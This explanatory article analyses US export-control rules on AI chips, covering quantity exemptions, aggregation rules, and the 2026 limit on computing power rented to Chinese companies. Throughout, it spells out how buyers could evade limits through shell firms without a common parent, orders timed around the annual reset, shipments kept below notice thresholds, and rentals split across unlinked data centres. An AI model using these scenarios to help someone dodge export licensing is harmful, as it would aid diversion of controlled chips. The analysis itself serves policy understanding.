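# Rules against splitting AI chip purchases to stay under quantity limits

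## What is a split purchase, and why do quantity limits invite it?

The United States requires sellers to get a licence before they ship the most capable AI chips to certain countries or customers. Such rules sometimes exempt small quantities. A split purchase is a large order that a buyer divides into parts small enough to be exempt.

Suppose a buyer wants 3,000 chips, and a seller needs a licence for any purchase above 1,700. If the buyer orders in its own name, the seller must apply and wait, and may be refused. So the buyer has five companies order 600 chips each. Each order is about a third of the limit, so the seller doesn't apply for a licence, and all 3,000 chips end up in one data centre. Two companies ordering 1,500 chips each would also have stayed under the limit, but using five leaves more room and makes each order look more ordinary.

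The companies are invented, but 1,700 chips is roughly what a US exemption of January 2025 allowed one buyer in a year.

*Splitting* is dividing a purchase in this way, whether among buyers, sellers or dates. *Structuring* is the legal term for splitting done to avoid a reporting or licensing duty. The term is familiar from US banking law, which requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers break up their deposits to stay below that figure. *Smurfing* is splitting through several recruited people, each of whom buys or deposits a permitted amount. Companies can also fill this role. A *shell firm* has little or no business of its own and exists to hold assets or place orders for someone else. The five companies in the example could well be shell firms.

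Structuring requires a motive, which is often hard to infer from order records. Three hospitals in one group may each buy chips from their own budgets and together exceed a limit that none of them had considered. Their orders would look much like those of three shell firms splitting a purchase to avoid the limit.

### Why have a limit at all?

Without an exemption for small orders, a hospital buying eight chips would go through the same licensing procedure as a company building a 50,000-chip data centre. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule that created the 1,700-chip exemption, gave roughly this reason. It said that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders fell below the limit, and that many came from universities, medical institutions and research organisations with clearly harmless purposes.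 Exempting them from licensing would speed up low-risk shipments.

There was also a security argument for the exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls and wrote the rule, said it was concerned about the most advanced AI models and "large clusters" of chips. *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters, described the exempt quantities as well below what is needed to train the most advanced models. That reasoning depends on the exempt quantities staying apart. Five full allowances in one building make a cluster of 8,500 chips, and the argument for exempting each allowance no longer applies to the whole cluster.

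Using an exemption instead of applying for a licence saves a modest amount of paperwork. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimates that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes and the paperwork for an exemption takes five, counting only the submission. Delay and the chance of a refusal probably matter more to most buyers.

Any quantity limit gives buyers just above it a reason to split their purchases. In the example, a buyer can order 1,700 chips without a licence, but ordering even one more means applying, waiting and not knowing the outcome. The buyer can avoid this for the price of registering another company. Splitting saves only a few weeks for a buyer that expects to get a licence quickly, but it allows a buyer that expects a refusal to make a purchase that would otherwise be blocked. It therefore appeals most to the buyers the licence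 requirement is meant to stop.

Changing the limit only moves the point at which a buyer suddenly needs a licence. With a limit of 100 chips, the buyer who wants 3,000 would need 30 companies instead of two, which is more expensive and harder to hide, but a university that wanted 101 chips would have to wait for a licence. A limit of 10,000 would exempt nearly everyone, and the buyer who wants 3,000 could order them all openly.

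### Three choices in adding up purchases

The usual answer to splitting is an *aggregation rule*, which counts several transactions as one when applying a limit. Its drafters must decide whose purchases to add together, over what period, and whether to include sales by different sellers. A gap in any of the three is enough for a buyer to get the 3,000 chips despite the limit.

The *counting unit* is the person, company, corporate group or facility whose transactions are added together. If the unit is the company, each of the five companies has its own allowance and the order needs no licence. If the unit is the corporate group and one parent owns all five, the total is 3,000 and the seller needs a licence. But the buyer can have a different individual hold the shares of each company, so that on paper they have no common parent and count as five groups. A wider unit helps only as far as somebody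 can establish who belongs to it.

The *counting window* is the period over which transactions are added together. If a rule limits buyers to 1,700 chips per calendar year, a single company can order 1,500 in late December and another 1,500 in early January without using shell companies. A rolling window, which covers the twelve months before each purchase, prevents this, but a buyer can still wait until the first order drops out of the count and then order again. A rule can also combine short and long windows. US limits on pseudoephedrine, a decongestant used to make methamphetamine, apply both per day and over 30 days. Longer windows catch more splitting, but they also catch more ordinary growth. A cloud company that buys 900 chips in March and 900 in October exceeds the annual limit without having split a purchase.

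The remaining choice is whether the limit applies to each seller separately or to all sellers together. Suppose a company buys 600 chips from each of five distributors in one month. If the limit applies to each seller separately, all five sales are lawful. If it covers all sellers together, the third sale breaks it by raising the total from 1,200 to 1,800. But each distributor knows only about its own 600 chips, so the illegal purchase may go through because nobody can add up the sales.

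Because these gaps multiply, a buyer with *n* companies, *s* sellers and *w* counting windows can obtain up to *L* × *n* × *s* × *w* chips under a limit of *L* if the rule doesn't add up purchases across any of them. With five companies and five sellers, a limit of 1,700 becomes 42,500 chips in a single window. Adding up purchases across sellers only reduces this to 8,500. Adding them up across the five companies as well restores the intended 1,700.

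### The export-law terms

BIS works under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial goods and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A *licence* is BIS's permission for a particular export. A *license exception* (the regulations use the American spelling) is a standing permission. According to BIS's *License Exceptions*, it allows exports that would otherwise require a licence, under stated conditions. The exporter decides for itself whether it meets the conditions and certifies that it does by using the exception. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke an exception without notice. Exceptions matter for splitting because an order under one can go ahead without the case-by-case review that a licence application brings.

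The 1,700-chip exemption was a license exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it removed most of the rule, including some license exceptions.

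The *ultimate consignee* is ordinarily the party abroad that finally receives the goods, and the *ultimate parent* is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. If a Singapore subsidiary of a Dutch group takes delivery of servers, the subsidiary is the ultimate consignee in the ordinary sense and the Dutch holding company is the ultimate parent. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, the text of the 1,700-chip exemption, instead defined the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so chips were counted by corporate group.

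*Country Group D:5* is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. China, which includes Hong Kong for export purposes, matters most for AI chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 countries as of January 2025, among them Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela; BIS has since removed Cambodia. The chip rules generally treat Macau like the D:5 countries. The restrictions also depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so a company in Malaysia whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing falls under the restrictions for D:5 buyers.

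### Counting computing power instead of chips

A limit of 1,700 chips would be easy to understand and easy to outgrow, since a buyer could fill it with whatever chip was the most powerful that year. The exemption therefore set its limit in *total processing performance* (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. BIS gave the current definition in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

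TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Either way the result is 4,800, which is one of the thresholds at which the control on AI chips begins. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest result counts.

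One detail of the definition halves many advertised figures. Some chips can skip zeros in the data, a feature known as sparsity, and manufacturers like to quote the faster speed that results. TPP uses the *dense* speed, without skipping. For the main version of its H100, a widely used AI chip, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second and marks the figure with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page for users of its computing cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the dense values are half. So the H100 performs about 989.5 trillion dense operations a second, and

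989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

The 8-bit figure leads to the same place: half of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 is again about 15,800.

In January 2026, BIS made exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP eligible for case-by-case review instead of near-automatic refusal, provided the chips also met a separate limit on memory speed. It named NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, so the 21,000 TPP threshold is a useful guide for newer chips. A chip at exactly 21,000 TPP would perform about 1,312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, since 1,312 × 16 is about 21,000. The exemption allowed 26,900,000 TPP a year, which works out as follows.

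| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP per chip | Chips within 26,900,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVL (a slower version) | 835.5 | about 13,400 | about 2,010 |
| H100 SXM (the main version) | 989.5 | about 15,800 | about 1,700 |
| A chip at the January 2026 line | about 1,312 | 21,000 | about 1,280 |

The exemption's "1,700 chips" were therefore 1,700 H100s. The same rule's national quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie equated with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, works out to the same 15,800 TPP per chip. The buyer in the example wants about 47.5 million TPP, and each of the five companies orders about 9.5 million. If the chips were twice as powerful as the H100, the allowance would cover about 850 of them, and an order of 600 would still be under the limit.

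### A false statement about the user is a different offence

Some chips reach forbidden buyers without any splitting. Suppose a trading company in Malaysia orders 200 chips, far fewer than 1,700, declares that it will use them itself, and sends them on to a firm in Shenzhen. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, unless one of a few listed license exceptions applied. The Shenzhen firm therefore had no small-order allowance to exceed. The offence is the false declaration about who will use the chips, and it would be the same with 20 chips.

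To distinguish splitting from other forms of evasion, we can ask whether one part of the order, taken alone, would still be lawful without a licence if the seller knew who was paying, who would own the chips and where they would run. If so, the buyer is splitting the purchase, and the remedy is to add the parts together. If even that part needed a licence, adding the parts together does not solve the problem, but checking who the user is and whether the chips are still where the seller sent them would help.

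The same scheme can involve both splitting and lying. If a Chinese company had ordered 3,000 chips through five Malaysian shell firms under the January 2025 exemption, it would have split the order and also lied five times, because the exemption excluded any buyer with an ultimate parent in a D:5 country. The purpose of the small orders would have been to avoid a licensing officer, who might have asked who controlled the shells. A sales record that showed five new companies each buying 600 chips might have raised suspicion, but officials would not have needed the total to prove a violation. If a Brazilian cloud company had instead ordered through five subsidiaries and openly named itself as the user, the total would have been the only evidence of a violation.

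Knowing who owns a buyer helps with both offences. It shows which purchases should count together towards the limit when checking for splitting, and it can show that even the first chip needed a licence when someone has made a false statement about the user.

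## How did US export rules count small orders, including small orders of AI chips?

US export rules banned splitting orders long before buyers had a reason to split orders of AI chips. The ban is part of *shipments of limited value* (LVS), a license exception that has been in the EAR since at least 1996. In January 2025, BIS added an exception only for AI chips, *Low Processing Performance* (LPP), which is the 1,700-chip exemption described above. BIS mainly forbids buyers and sellers to divide orders under LVS, but it intended to add up orders under LPP.

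### How LVS deals with divided orders

BIS gives each entry on its list of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List, a code called the export control classification number (ECCN). Some entries have an LVS limit in dollars. An exporter needs no licence for an order if the goods under each entry are worth no more than that entry's limit and are going to a country in Country Group B, a long list of destinations that leaves out China. The examples here use a limit of $5,000, as BIS does in its own worked example.

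The limit applies to each order, and one shipment may contain several eligible orders. If a laboratory asks for $15,000 of sensors and the exporter records this as three orders of $5,000, the exporter has broken the rule that orders "may not be split". Recording it as one order but sending it in three boxes breaks the same rule. The exporter may use any number of boxes for an order that is already within the limit.

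That clause applies only to splitting a single order. BIS defines an order as a communication in which a foreign buyer, or its representative, expresses an intent to import goods from the exporter. A laboratory that wants $15,000 of sensors can therefore send three requests two weeks apart, and the exporter will receive three separate orders, so no order has been split. A broader clause covers this case by forbidding exporters and consignees (the parties who receive the goods) to "structure or adjust orders" to meet the limit, whether they act together or individually. The laboratory can therefore break the rule without the exporter knowing. Read literally, "adjust" also covers a laboratory that wanted $5,200 of sensors and dropped one to get below $5,000.

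An exporter can see three similar requests in six weeks in its own order book, but it can't easily tell whether they were one purchase split into three. That depends on what the laboratory intended, and the evidence is in the laboratory's emails and budgets. BIS can look for the pattern afterwards because it requires exporters to keep records of what they ship under an exception, but it has much less access to a foreign buyer's files.

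An exporter could also try to stay under the limit by understating the price. To prevent this, BIS requires exporters to use the actual selling price or the current US market price, whichever is higher, so invoicing a $9,000 instrument at $4,900 doesn't bring it within the limit. This rule is the easiest of the LVS conditions to check, since the exporter knows its own prices and an investigator can compare them with what US customers pay.

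BIS also sets a yearly cap that applies regardless of intent. Exports to one consignee under one ECCN may not exceed 12 times the order limit in a calendar year, or $60,000 in the example. The laboratory can place twelve full orders a year and then needs a licence. The cap applies to the ultimate consignee even if its goods arrive through several intermediate consignees, such as freight forwarders. It also applies to each intermediate consignee, so a forwarder can't use a separate full allowance for each customer.

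The cap leaves some of the gaps described earlier. Two sister companies that each take delivery count as two consignees, so each has its own $60,000 limit, and the total resets every 1 January. BIS doesn't explicitly say whether sales by different exporters count together, although the phrase "the total value of exports" to a consignee suggests that they do. Either way, an exporter knows only its own sales, and the buyer doesn't have to declare what it has bought elsewhere. The government can find the total more easily, because exporters must enter the exception's code and the ECCN on any electronic export filing that a shipment requires.

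### Could anyone ship AI chips under LVS?

Until January 2025, some AI chips were eligible for LVS, the license exception for low-value shipments. These chips were in category 3A001.z, for chips that already fell under an older entry on the control list and also met the thresholds for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set out the AI Diffusion Rule, withdrew LVS from the whole category. BIS said exporters could otherwise have used LVS to avoid the volume limits, certificates and reports attached to its new chip exceptions.

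The old LVS eligibility was probably of little use for large chips. An H100 sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so if the limit was anywhere near $5,000, a single chip would have exceeded it, and invoicing it at a lower price would not have made it eligible. LVS also didn't cover exports to China, which is outside Country Group B. As of December 2025, BIS allowed only a few exceptions for AI chips going to countries it considered risky, or to any company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and LVS was not one of them.

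### What LPP added together

Under LPP, BIS allowed each ultimate consignee 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, with no limit on the size of each order or the number of shipments or sellers. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the allowance was 1,699 H100s, which the examples below round to 1,700.

The wording of the yearly limit closely follows the LVS cap, which BIS seems to have used as a starting point. BIS made two changes that affect splitting. First, it stated that the total covers shipments "by all exporters and reexporters", a point that LVS leaves open. (A reexporter ships US-controlled goods from one foreign country to another.) Second, it counted shipments by the buyer's ultimate parent, so a buyer could not get around the limit by ordering through its subsidiaries.

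BIS did not carry over the ban on splitting and structuring. The ban would have been redundant within one corporate group, since dividing a purchase doesn't change the group's total. It would have mattered for a buyer that used companies with no common parent, or that spread a purchase over two calendar years. BIS would have had to rely on the general offence of evading the export rules against such a buyer.

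In the *Framework*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also described the buyer, or ultimate consignee, simply as the entity "that has ownership over the items". If five subsidiaries each buy and own their chips, that description fits each of them, so the group would get five allowances instead of the one it gets under the regulation's definition. The regulation is binding, but an exporter that had read only BIS's explanation could have counted wrongly in good faith.

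BIS let companies with headquarters in the United States or one of 18 close allies count the chips they owned against the allowance of whoever would operate them. A German company could thus have owned 1,700 chips run by one hospital in Brazil and another 1,700 run by a second hospital, using each hospital's allowance. A Brazilian owner would have had to count all 3,400 against its own allowance. This rule probably suited companies that finance equipment for others, but it also let one owner lawfully hold several allowances' worth of chips.

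BIS ruled out sales through distributors. Perkins Coie took this to mean that the seller had to send the chips directly to the ultimate consignee. The regulation does mention intermediate consignees, so presumably a freight forwarder could carry the chips but a reseller couldn't buy them first. Without a reseller, the exporter would at least have known the name of the company it was selling to.

### The certificate and the notices

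Four pieces of paperwork were supposed to keep the count.

| Document | Sender and recipient | Timing | What BIS could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Buyer to seller | Before shipment | The number of chips; chips on order; the location of the parent's headquarters |
| Copy of the certificate | Seller to BIS | Within 30 days after shipment | The same |
| Notice of a large shipment | Seller to BIS | Before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) | Smaller shipments |
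| Notice that the limit is reached | Buyer to BIS | On receiving the shipment that uses up the allowance | A buyer that stops just short, or stays silent |

In the certificate, the buyer acknowledged that chips of a given description would arrive under LPP and promised not to pass them to prohibited users. The buyer also certified that it had not received 26,900,000 TPP under the exception that year. The form asked for a general description of the goods and their ECCN, but not the quantity. BIS could have used these certificates to see who was buying chips, but not to add up how many they bought.

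The certificate also covered only chips the buyer had already "received", so a buyer that had ordered five full allowances, none of which had arrived, could truthfully sign five certificates on the same day. A buyer that had already received 1,600 chips could also truthfully sign one while ordering 1,700 more. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the buyer would also certify that the new order wouldn't take it over the limit, but the certificate in the regulation leaves this out. Including it would have dealt with the second buyer and, depending on how one counts pending orders, perhaps the first. The second buyer's shipment would still have broken the yearly limit, but the seller would have held a true certificate and had no reason to stop the sale.

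The certificate also didn't require the buyer to state where its ultimate parent was headquartered. LPP excluded companies with a parent in a D:5 country, so the seller had to find this out for itself.

The advance notice was the only document certain to reach BIS before the chips left, and a seller could easily avoid having to send it. A seller could divide a full allowance into eight shipments of 200 H100s and one of 99, and no shipment would reach the 3.2 million TPP that triggered the notice. LPP allowed any number of shipments, so a seller could have split an order this way for ordinary logistical reasons.

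### Five affiliates, 1,700 chips each

Suppose a Brazilian cloud company has five subsidiaries, and in March each orders 1,700 H100s from a different exporter. The group has ordered 8,500 chips, or about 134.5 million TPP.

This case is easy under the regulation. The Brazilian parent is the ultimate consignee of all five orders, and sales by all exporters count towards its limit. It may receive 1,700 chips without a licence, and the exporters need licences for the other 6,800. The subsidiaries' different names and freight forwarders make no difference.

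Each exporter, however, sees only one order for 1,700 chips, which is exactly what the exception allows, and asks for a certificate. If the parent signs all five certificates before any chips arrive, they are all true. If each subsidiary signs in its own name, the certificates name the wrong consignee, but an exporter would notice only by tracing the subsidiary's ownership. Even then, it would not learn about the other four orders. BIS gave exporters no way to ask how much of a buyer's allowance was left.

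That leaves BIS, and how soon it could act depends on how the chips are shipped. If each exporter sends its 1,700 chips together, BIS gets five notices before the chips leave. It could add these up in time if somebody reads the emails and the emails name the parent company. The regulation didn't say what a notice had to contain or how long the exporter had to wait after sending it, so an email on the morning of the flight would have been enough. BIS was stricter with *Notified Advanced Computing*, an exception for less powerful chips going to China and other D:5 countries. Exporters using that exception have to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping.

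If the exporters instead send the chips in lots of 200 or fewer, BIS gets no advance notice. For a lot that leaves on 10 March, the copy of the certificate is due by 9 April. BIS would then have to notice that certificates from five exporters concern one group, and find the quantities elsewhere. US export filings would show the quantities for chips that left from the United States. They would not cover chips that went straight from a factory in Taiwan to Brazil, so BIS would have to ask the sellers for those quantities.

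By then the chips would probably be in use. BIS can stop a shipment under any license exception or order the return of one already on its way, but these powers are most useful before delivery. After delivery, BIS could investigate and punish, which might deter the next buyer without getting the 6,800 chips back.

The parent was supposed to fill part of this gap by telling BIS when it had used up its allowance. An honest parent would do so after the first 1,700 chips, and BIS might then ask about the other orders. But BIS had no duty to tell the other four exporters, and a parent that meant to exceed the limit would be unlikely to report reaching it.

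If the five companies had no common parent on paper, they would have had five allowances. BIS could argue that whoever really controlled the companies had "ultimate ownership" of the chips, but it would first have to find that person. LPP didn't cover transfers within a country, so one company couldn't have used it to pass its chips on to another. But bringing the chips together afterwards might not have been an offence under LPP if each company kept its own chips and they all rented space in the same building, because arguably they would have transferred nothing.

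### The reset on 1 January

LPP's limit applied per calendar year, so a group could receive one full allowance in December and another within two weeks, in January, naming the same parent on both certificates. The two allowances totaled 3,400 chips, or about 53.8 million TPP.

LVS has the same reset, but its ban on structuring still applies. A laboratory that splits one $10,000 order in half between December and January has broken the LVS rules, while a cloud company that timed its chip purchases the same way would have complied with LPP as written.

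A buyer could combine both methods. Five companies with no common parent on paper could together have obtained 8,500 chips in December and another 8,500 in January.

BIS also left it unclear which year a shipment belonged to. The limit applied to exports per calendar year, but BIS defined cumulative TPP by what the consignee had received in a calendar year. Chips that left on 28 December and arrived on 4 January would count toward the old year under the first wording and the new year under the second. A company that bought steadily all year, with no intent to evade the limit, would not have known which total to use.

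In the same rule, BIS began requiring exporters who used Notified Advanced Computing to list the buyer's approvals over a rolling window of the past 12 months, but it didn't ask LPP buyers for anything similar.

### Why BIS accepted the risk

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered the exempt quantities too small for training the most advanced models. The *Framework* allowed such purchases as long as BIS received notice of them.

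Other figures in the same rule show how much splitting it would have taken to undermine this reasoning. BIS based its limits for data-centre companies it had vetted on clusters about 12 months behind those needed to train the most advanced models. For the first quarter of 2025, the limit was 633 million TPP per company in each country, or about 40,000 H100s. A buyer would have needed 24 full LPP allowances to match that. Twelve unconnected companies could have collected them in a few weeks by each using one allowance just before the January reset and another just after. The vetted companies' limit was to rise to 4.27 billion TPP by the end of 2026, or 159 LPP allowances, while the LPP allowance stayed the same. LPP would therefore have become a slower way to build a cluster near the frontier, though a buyer with more modest aims could still have gained a lot from five or ten allowances.

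At $30,000 a chip, 24 allowances of H100s would also have cost more than a billion dollars. A buyer with that much money could afford to register companies, but would find it harder to hide the money's common source from 24 sellers, or from a few sellers that each see several of the orders.

BIS justified the worldwide licence requirement partly by citing "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It addressed this in LPP by considering the buyer's ultimate parent company.

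The AI developer Anthropic warned in April 2025 that the exemption could help smugglers, and asked for a lower limit in countries that were not close allies. A lower limit would not have helped sellers learn about one another's sales.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned enforcement that month. BIS repealed the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), where it also introduced new limits and stated that the rule "has never been enforced".

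Morrison Foerster reported that BIS kept the rule's license exception for chip manufacturing. But BIS removed LPP, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that lists the repealed provisions by section number. A newsletter is a weak source for a point of law, but its list is consistent with BIS's statement that it was rescinding the regulations that implemented the rule.

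There is no public record of any shipment under LPP, and there were probably few or none. Before 15 May 2025, an exporter selling to Brazil did not yet have to comply with the worldwide licence requirement, so it did not need an exception. After BIS's announcement, it had little reason to expect BIS to enforce the requirement.

LPP could have been more useful in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, where exporters of AI chips had needed licences since 2023 and buyers were eligible under the exception's own terms. But LPP, like LVS, was missing from the short list of exceptions that BIS allowed for AI chips going to those countries, at least in the December 2025 text. This may have been a drafting mistake, since BIS had intended LPP to cover every country except Macau and those in the D:5 group. Even so, an exporter that relied on LPP would have been taking a serious risk,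 especially since, as Morrison Foerster noted, it was unclear after May 2025 which parts of the rule remained valid.

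## Which quantity limits on AI chips apply now, and what do they add up?

BIS no longer exempts small orders of AI chips, but since 19 November 2026 it has limited how much computing power data centres abroad may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The limit is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. It applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company can stay under it by renting from several unconnected operators. On the same day, BIS began requiring licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. That requirement applies from the first chip, unless the buyer is American.

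### The limit on rented computing power

Renting chips used to be a simple way around the export rules. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, a company in Beijing that couldn't buy an H100 could rent thousands in Malaysia. In its new rule, BIS also makes claims about whether some of these past arrangements were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable".

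The new limit targets rentals to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau (*covered customers* below). BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips rather than to the rental contract, so an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives covered customers more than 12 million TPP. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't escape the requirement by deliberately not asking. Indirect access also counts, so a data centre can't avoid the limit by renting to a Singapore reseller that serves a company in Beijing.

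If a data centre takes on a covered customer years after buying its chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, such as a company that bought the chips second-hand. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS may restrict exports to those that continue without one. BIS reviews applications case by case.

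A data centre can rent out at most 757 H100s, or 571 chips at 21,000 TPP each, to covered customers without exceeding the limit.

Splitting a chip order doesn't remove the need for a licence. Suppose a Japanese operator wants 3,000 H100s to rent to a company in Beijing, and buys 600 from each of five distributors. Every distributor that knows the plan needs a licence, because the requirement depends on how much computing power the data centre will give covered customers, not on the size of each order. Even an order for eight chips would need one if they were going into the same data centre. The rule's weakness is that it depends on what the distributors know. An operator that wants to avoid the requirement has to mislead them about its customers, and smaller orders might help with that by attracting fewer questions.

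BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks which products to show an online shopper. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s to run such a system without anyone needing a licence under the new control. To rely on the exemption, an operator has to know what its customer is running as well as how many chips the customer is using.

### Whose use counts towards the 12 million?

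Suppose a data centre has 2,000 H100s and rents 300 to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. Customers from other countries use the remaining 1,100. Whether the data centre exceeds the limit depends on which chips BIS adds together.

| What BIS might add up | H100s counted | TPP | Over 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One covered customer's use | 300 | 4.7 million | No |
| All covered customers' use at the site | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes |
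| The data centre's whole capacity | 2,000 | 31.7 million | Yes |

The last of these has the least support, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the limit in terms of what a data centre provides to covered customers, not what it owns. BIS's wording does not settle which of the other two is right. Its explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and in others to computing power provided to "companies" headquartered there. The law firms differ in the same way: Wiley Rein uses the singular and Morrison Foerster the plural.

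The rule's purpose doesn't settle it either. BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models on rented chips. If it counted each customer separately, one building could supply 20 Chinese companies with 700 H100s each, or 14,000 in total, which seems a strange result given that aim. But 20 unrelated companies with 700 chips each are not in the same position as one company with 14,000.

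An operator that wants to be safe should add up the chips used by all its covered customers, which also protects it against splitting. If a Beijing group rents 300 chips through each of five subsidiaries at one site, the total is 1,500 chips, or 23.7 million TPP, whether or not the operator realises that the five belong together. It only has to establish that each is a covered customer. If BIS counts customers separately, the operator also needs to know whether to treat the subsidiaries as one. The ultimate parent clearly determines whether a customer is covered. Under LPP, BIS also added up the use of all customers with the same parent, but it doesn't necessarily do so here.

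Shared capacity makes the counting harder. Many cloud customers draw on a common pool of chips instead of renting particular ones, and may use 100 chips one day and 1,000 the next. An operator would have to decide whether to count the average, the peak or everything the customer could have used. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to covered customers from the rest. With a separate block of 700 H100s, an operator could easily show that these customers can't exceed the limit, but chips would sit idle when the customers didn't need them.

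### When are data centres linked?

An operator could try to stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. BIS therefore also applies the limit to "linked data centers". In Morrison Foerster's summary, data centres are linked if they are networked to work as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data, and digital links can be enough.

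Suppose an operator gives a Chinese company 500 H100s in each of two buildings. If the buildings are linked, BIS counts all 1,000 chips together, and their 15.8 million TPP is over the limit. If the buildings are not linked, BIS counts each one separately, and 7.9 million TPP is within the limit.

The limit therefore applies to each network of data centres, rather than to each company that owns them. Two operators that run their sites as one system might have to count them together, which a limit by owner wouldn't require. But a single operator can also serve the same customer from several separate sites without counting them together. A large cloud company probably couldn't do this without changing how it operates, because it typically moves work and data between its sites. A company that rents out bare servers in unconnected buildings might already be able to do so.

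The customer might also connect the sites itself. A company in Beijing could write software that divides one training run between two data centres whose operators have never dealt with each other. The sites would then share a workload, possibly without the operators noticing, but it isn't obvious that the customer's software alone would make them linked.

### Renting 700 chips from each of five operators

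Suppose a Beijing company rents 700 H100s from each of five operators in different countries. The operators have no common owner and no network between them, and none has another covered customer. Each provides about 11.1 million TPP. Together they provide 3,500 H100s, or 55.4 million TPP, which is more than four and a half times the limit.

The limit doesn't appear to cover a company that splits its rentals among five unconnected data centres, because BIS doesn't add those rentals together. This is true even if the company signs all five contracts in its own name and an operator knows about the other four. LPP, by contrast, counted a buyer's purchases from all sellers together.

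A small change could put one of the operators over the limit. If another Chinese company rented 60 H100s at the same site, and BIS adds covered customers' chips together, the site would be providing 760 chips and its operator would need a licence. BIS could also argue that the Beijing company had divided its rentals to evade the export rules, which is a separate offence. It would need evidence of intent, and the company could answer that it had simply kept each rental within the published limit.

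How much the company would gain depends on how it would use the chips. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange results constantly, so five distant blocks of 700 are much less useful than 3,500 chips in one place. Answering users' questions with a finished model is easier to divide, because each site can run its own copies. BIS says it is concerned about both uses. To match the 633 million TPP that BIS associated in early 2025 with clusters about a year behind the frontier, the company would need 53 operators, which would be far harder to find than five.

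The limit also has no counting window. TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do, so a customer can keep 700 H100s for a day or for three years. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for training, 700 H100s would perform this many operations in a year:

700 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 8.7 × 10²⁴.

The European Union's AI Act counts the operations used to train a model. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on its developer. A year's training on one block of 700 chips would fall just short. If the developer managed to train a single model on all five blocks, the total would be about 4.4 × 10²⁵, which would exceed the threshold even though five operators had supplied the chips. However, the threshold doesn't restrict buying or renting chips, and it depends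 on the developer knowing and reporting its own total.

### Five countries where every chip needs a licence

In the second part of the new rule, BIS has added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which AI chips need a licence, because it considers chips sent there more likely than normal to be diverted to someone else. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. An exporter can still send any number of chips to a Japanese company in Japan without a licence, unless it knows of a forbidden use, such as renting too much computing power to Chinese companies.

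BIS has not given the five countries a new small-order allowance to replace LPP. A supplier therefore needs a licence to send eight H100s to a Brazilian hospital, just as it would to send 8,000 to a Brazilian cloud company. The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule may have made LVS available again for some AI chips, but the LVS dollar limit would probably be too low for even one H100.

Splitting an order achieves nothing when no quantity is exempt. The Brazilian company with five subsidiaries, which might have tried to obtain five allowances under LPP, would now need a licence for every order. This requirement mainly burdens small buyers with harmless purposes, whom LPP was meant to spare.

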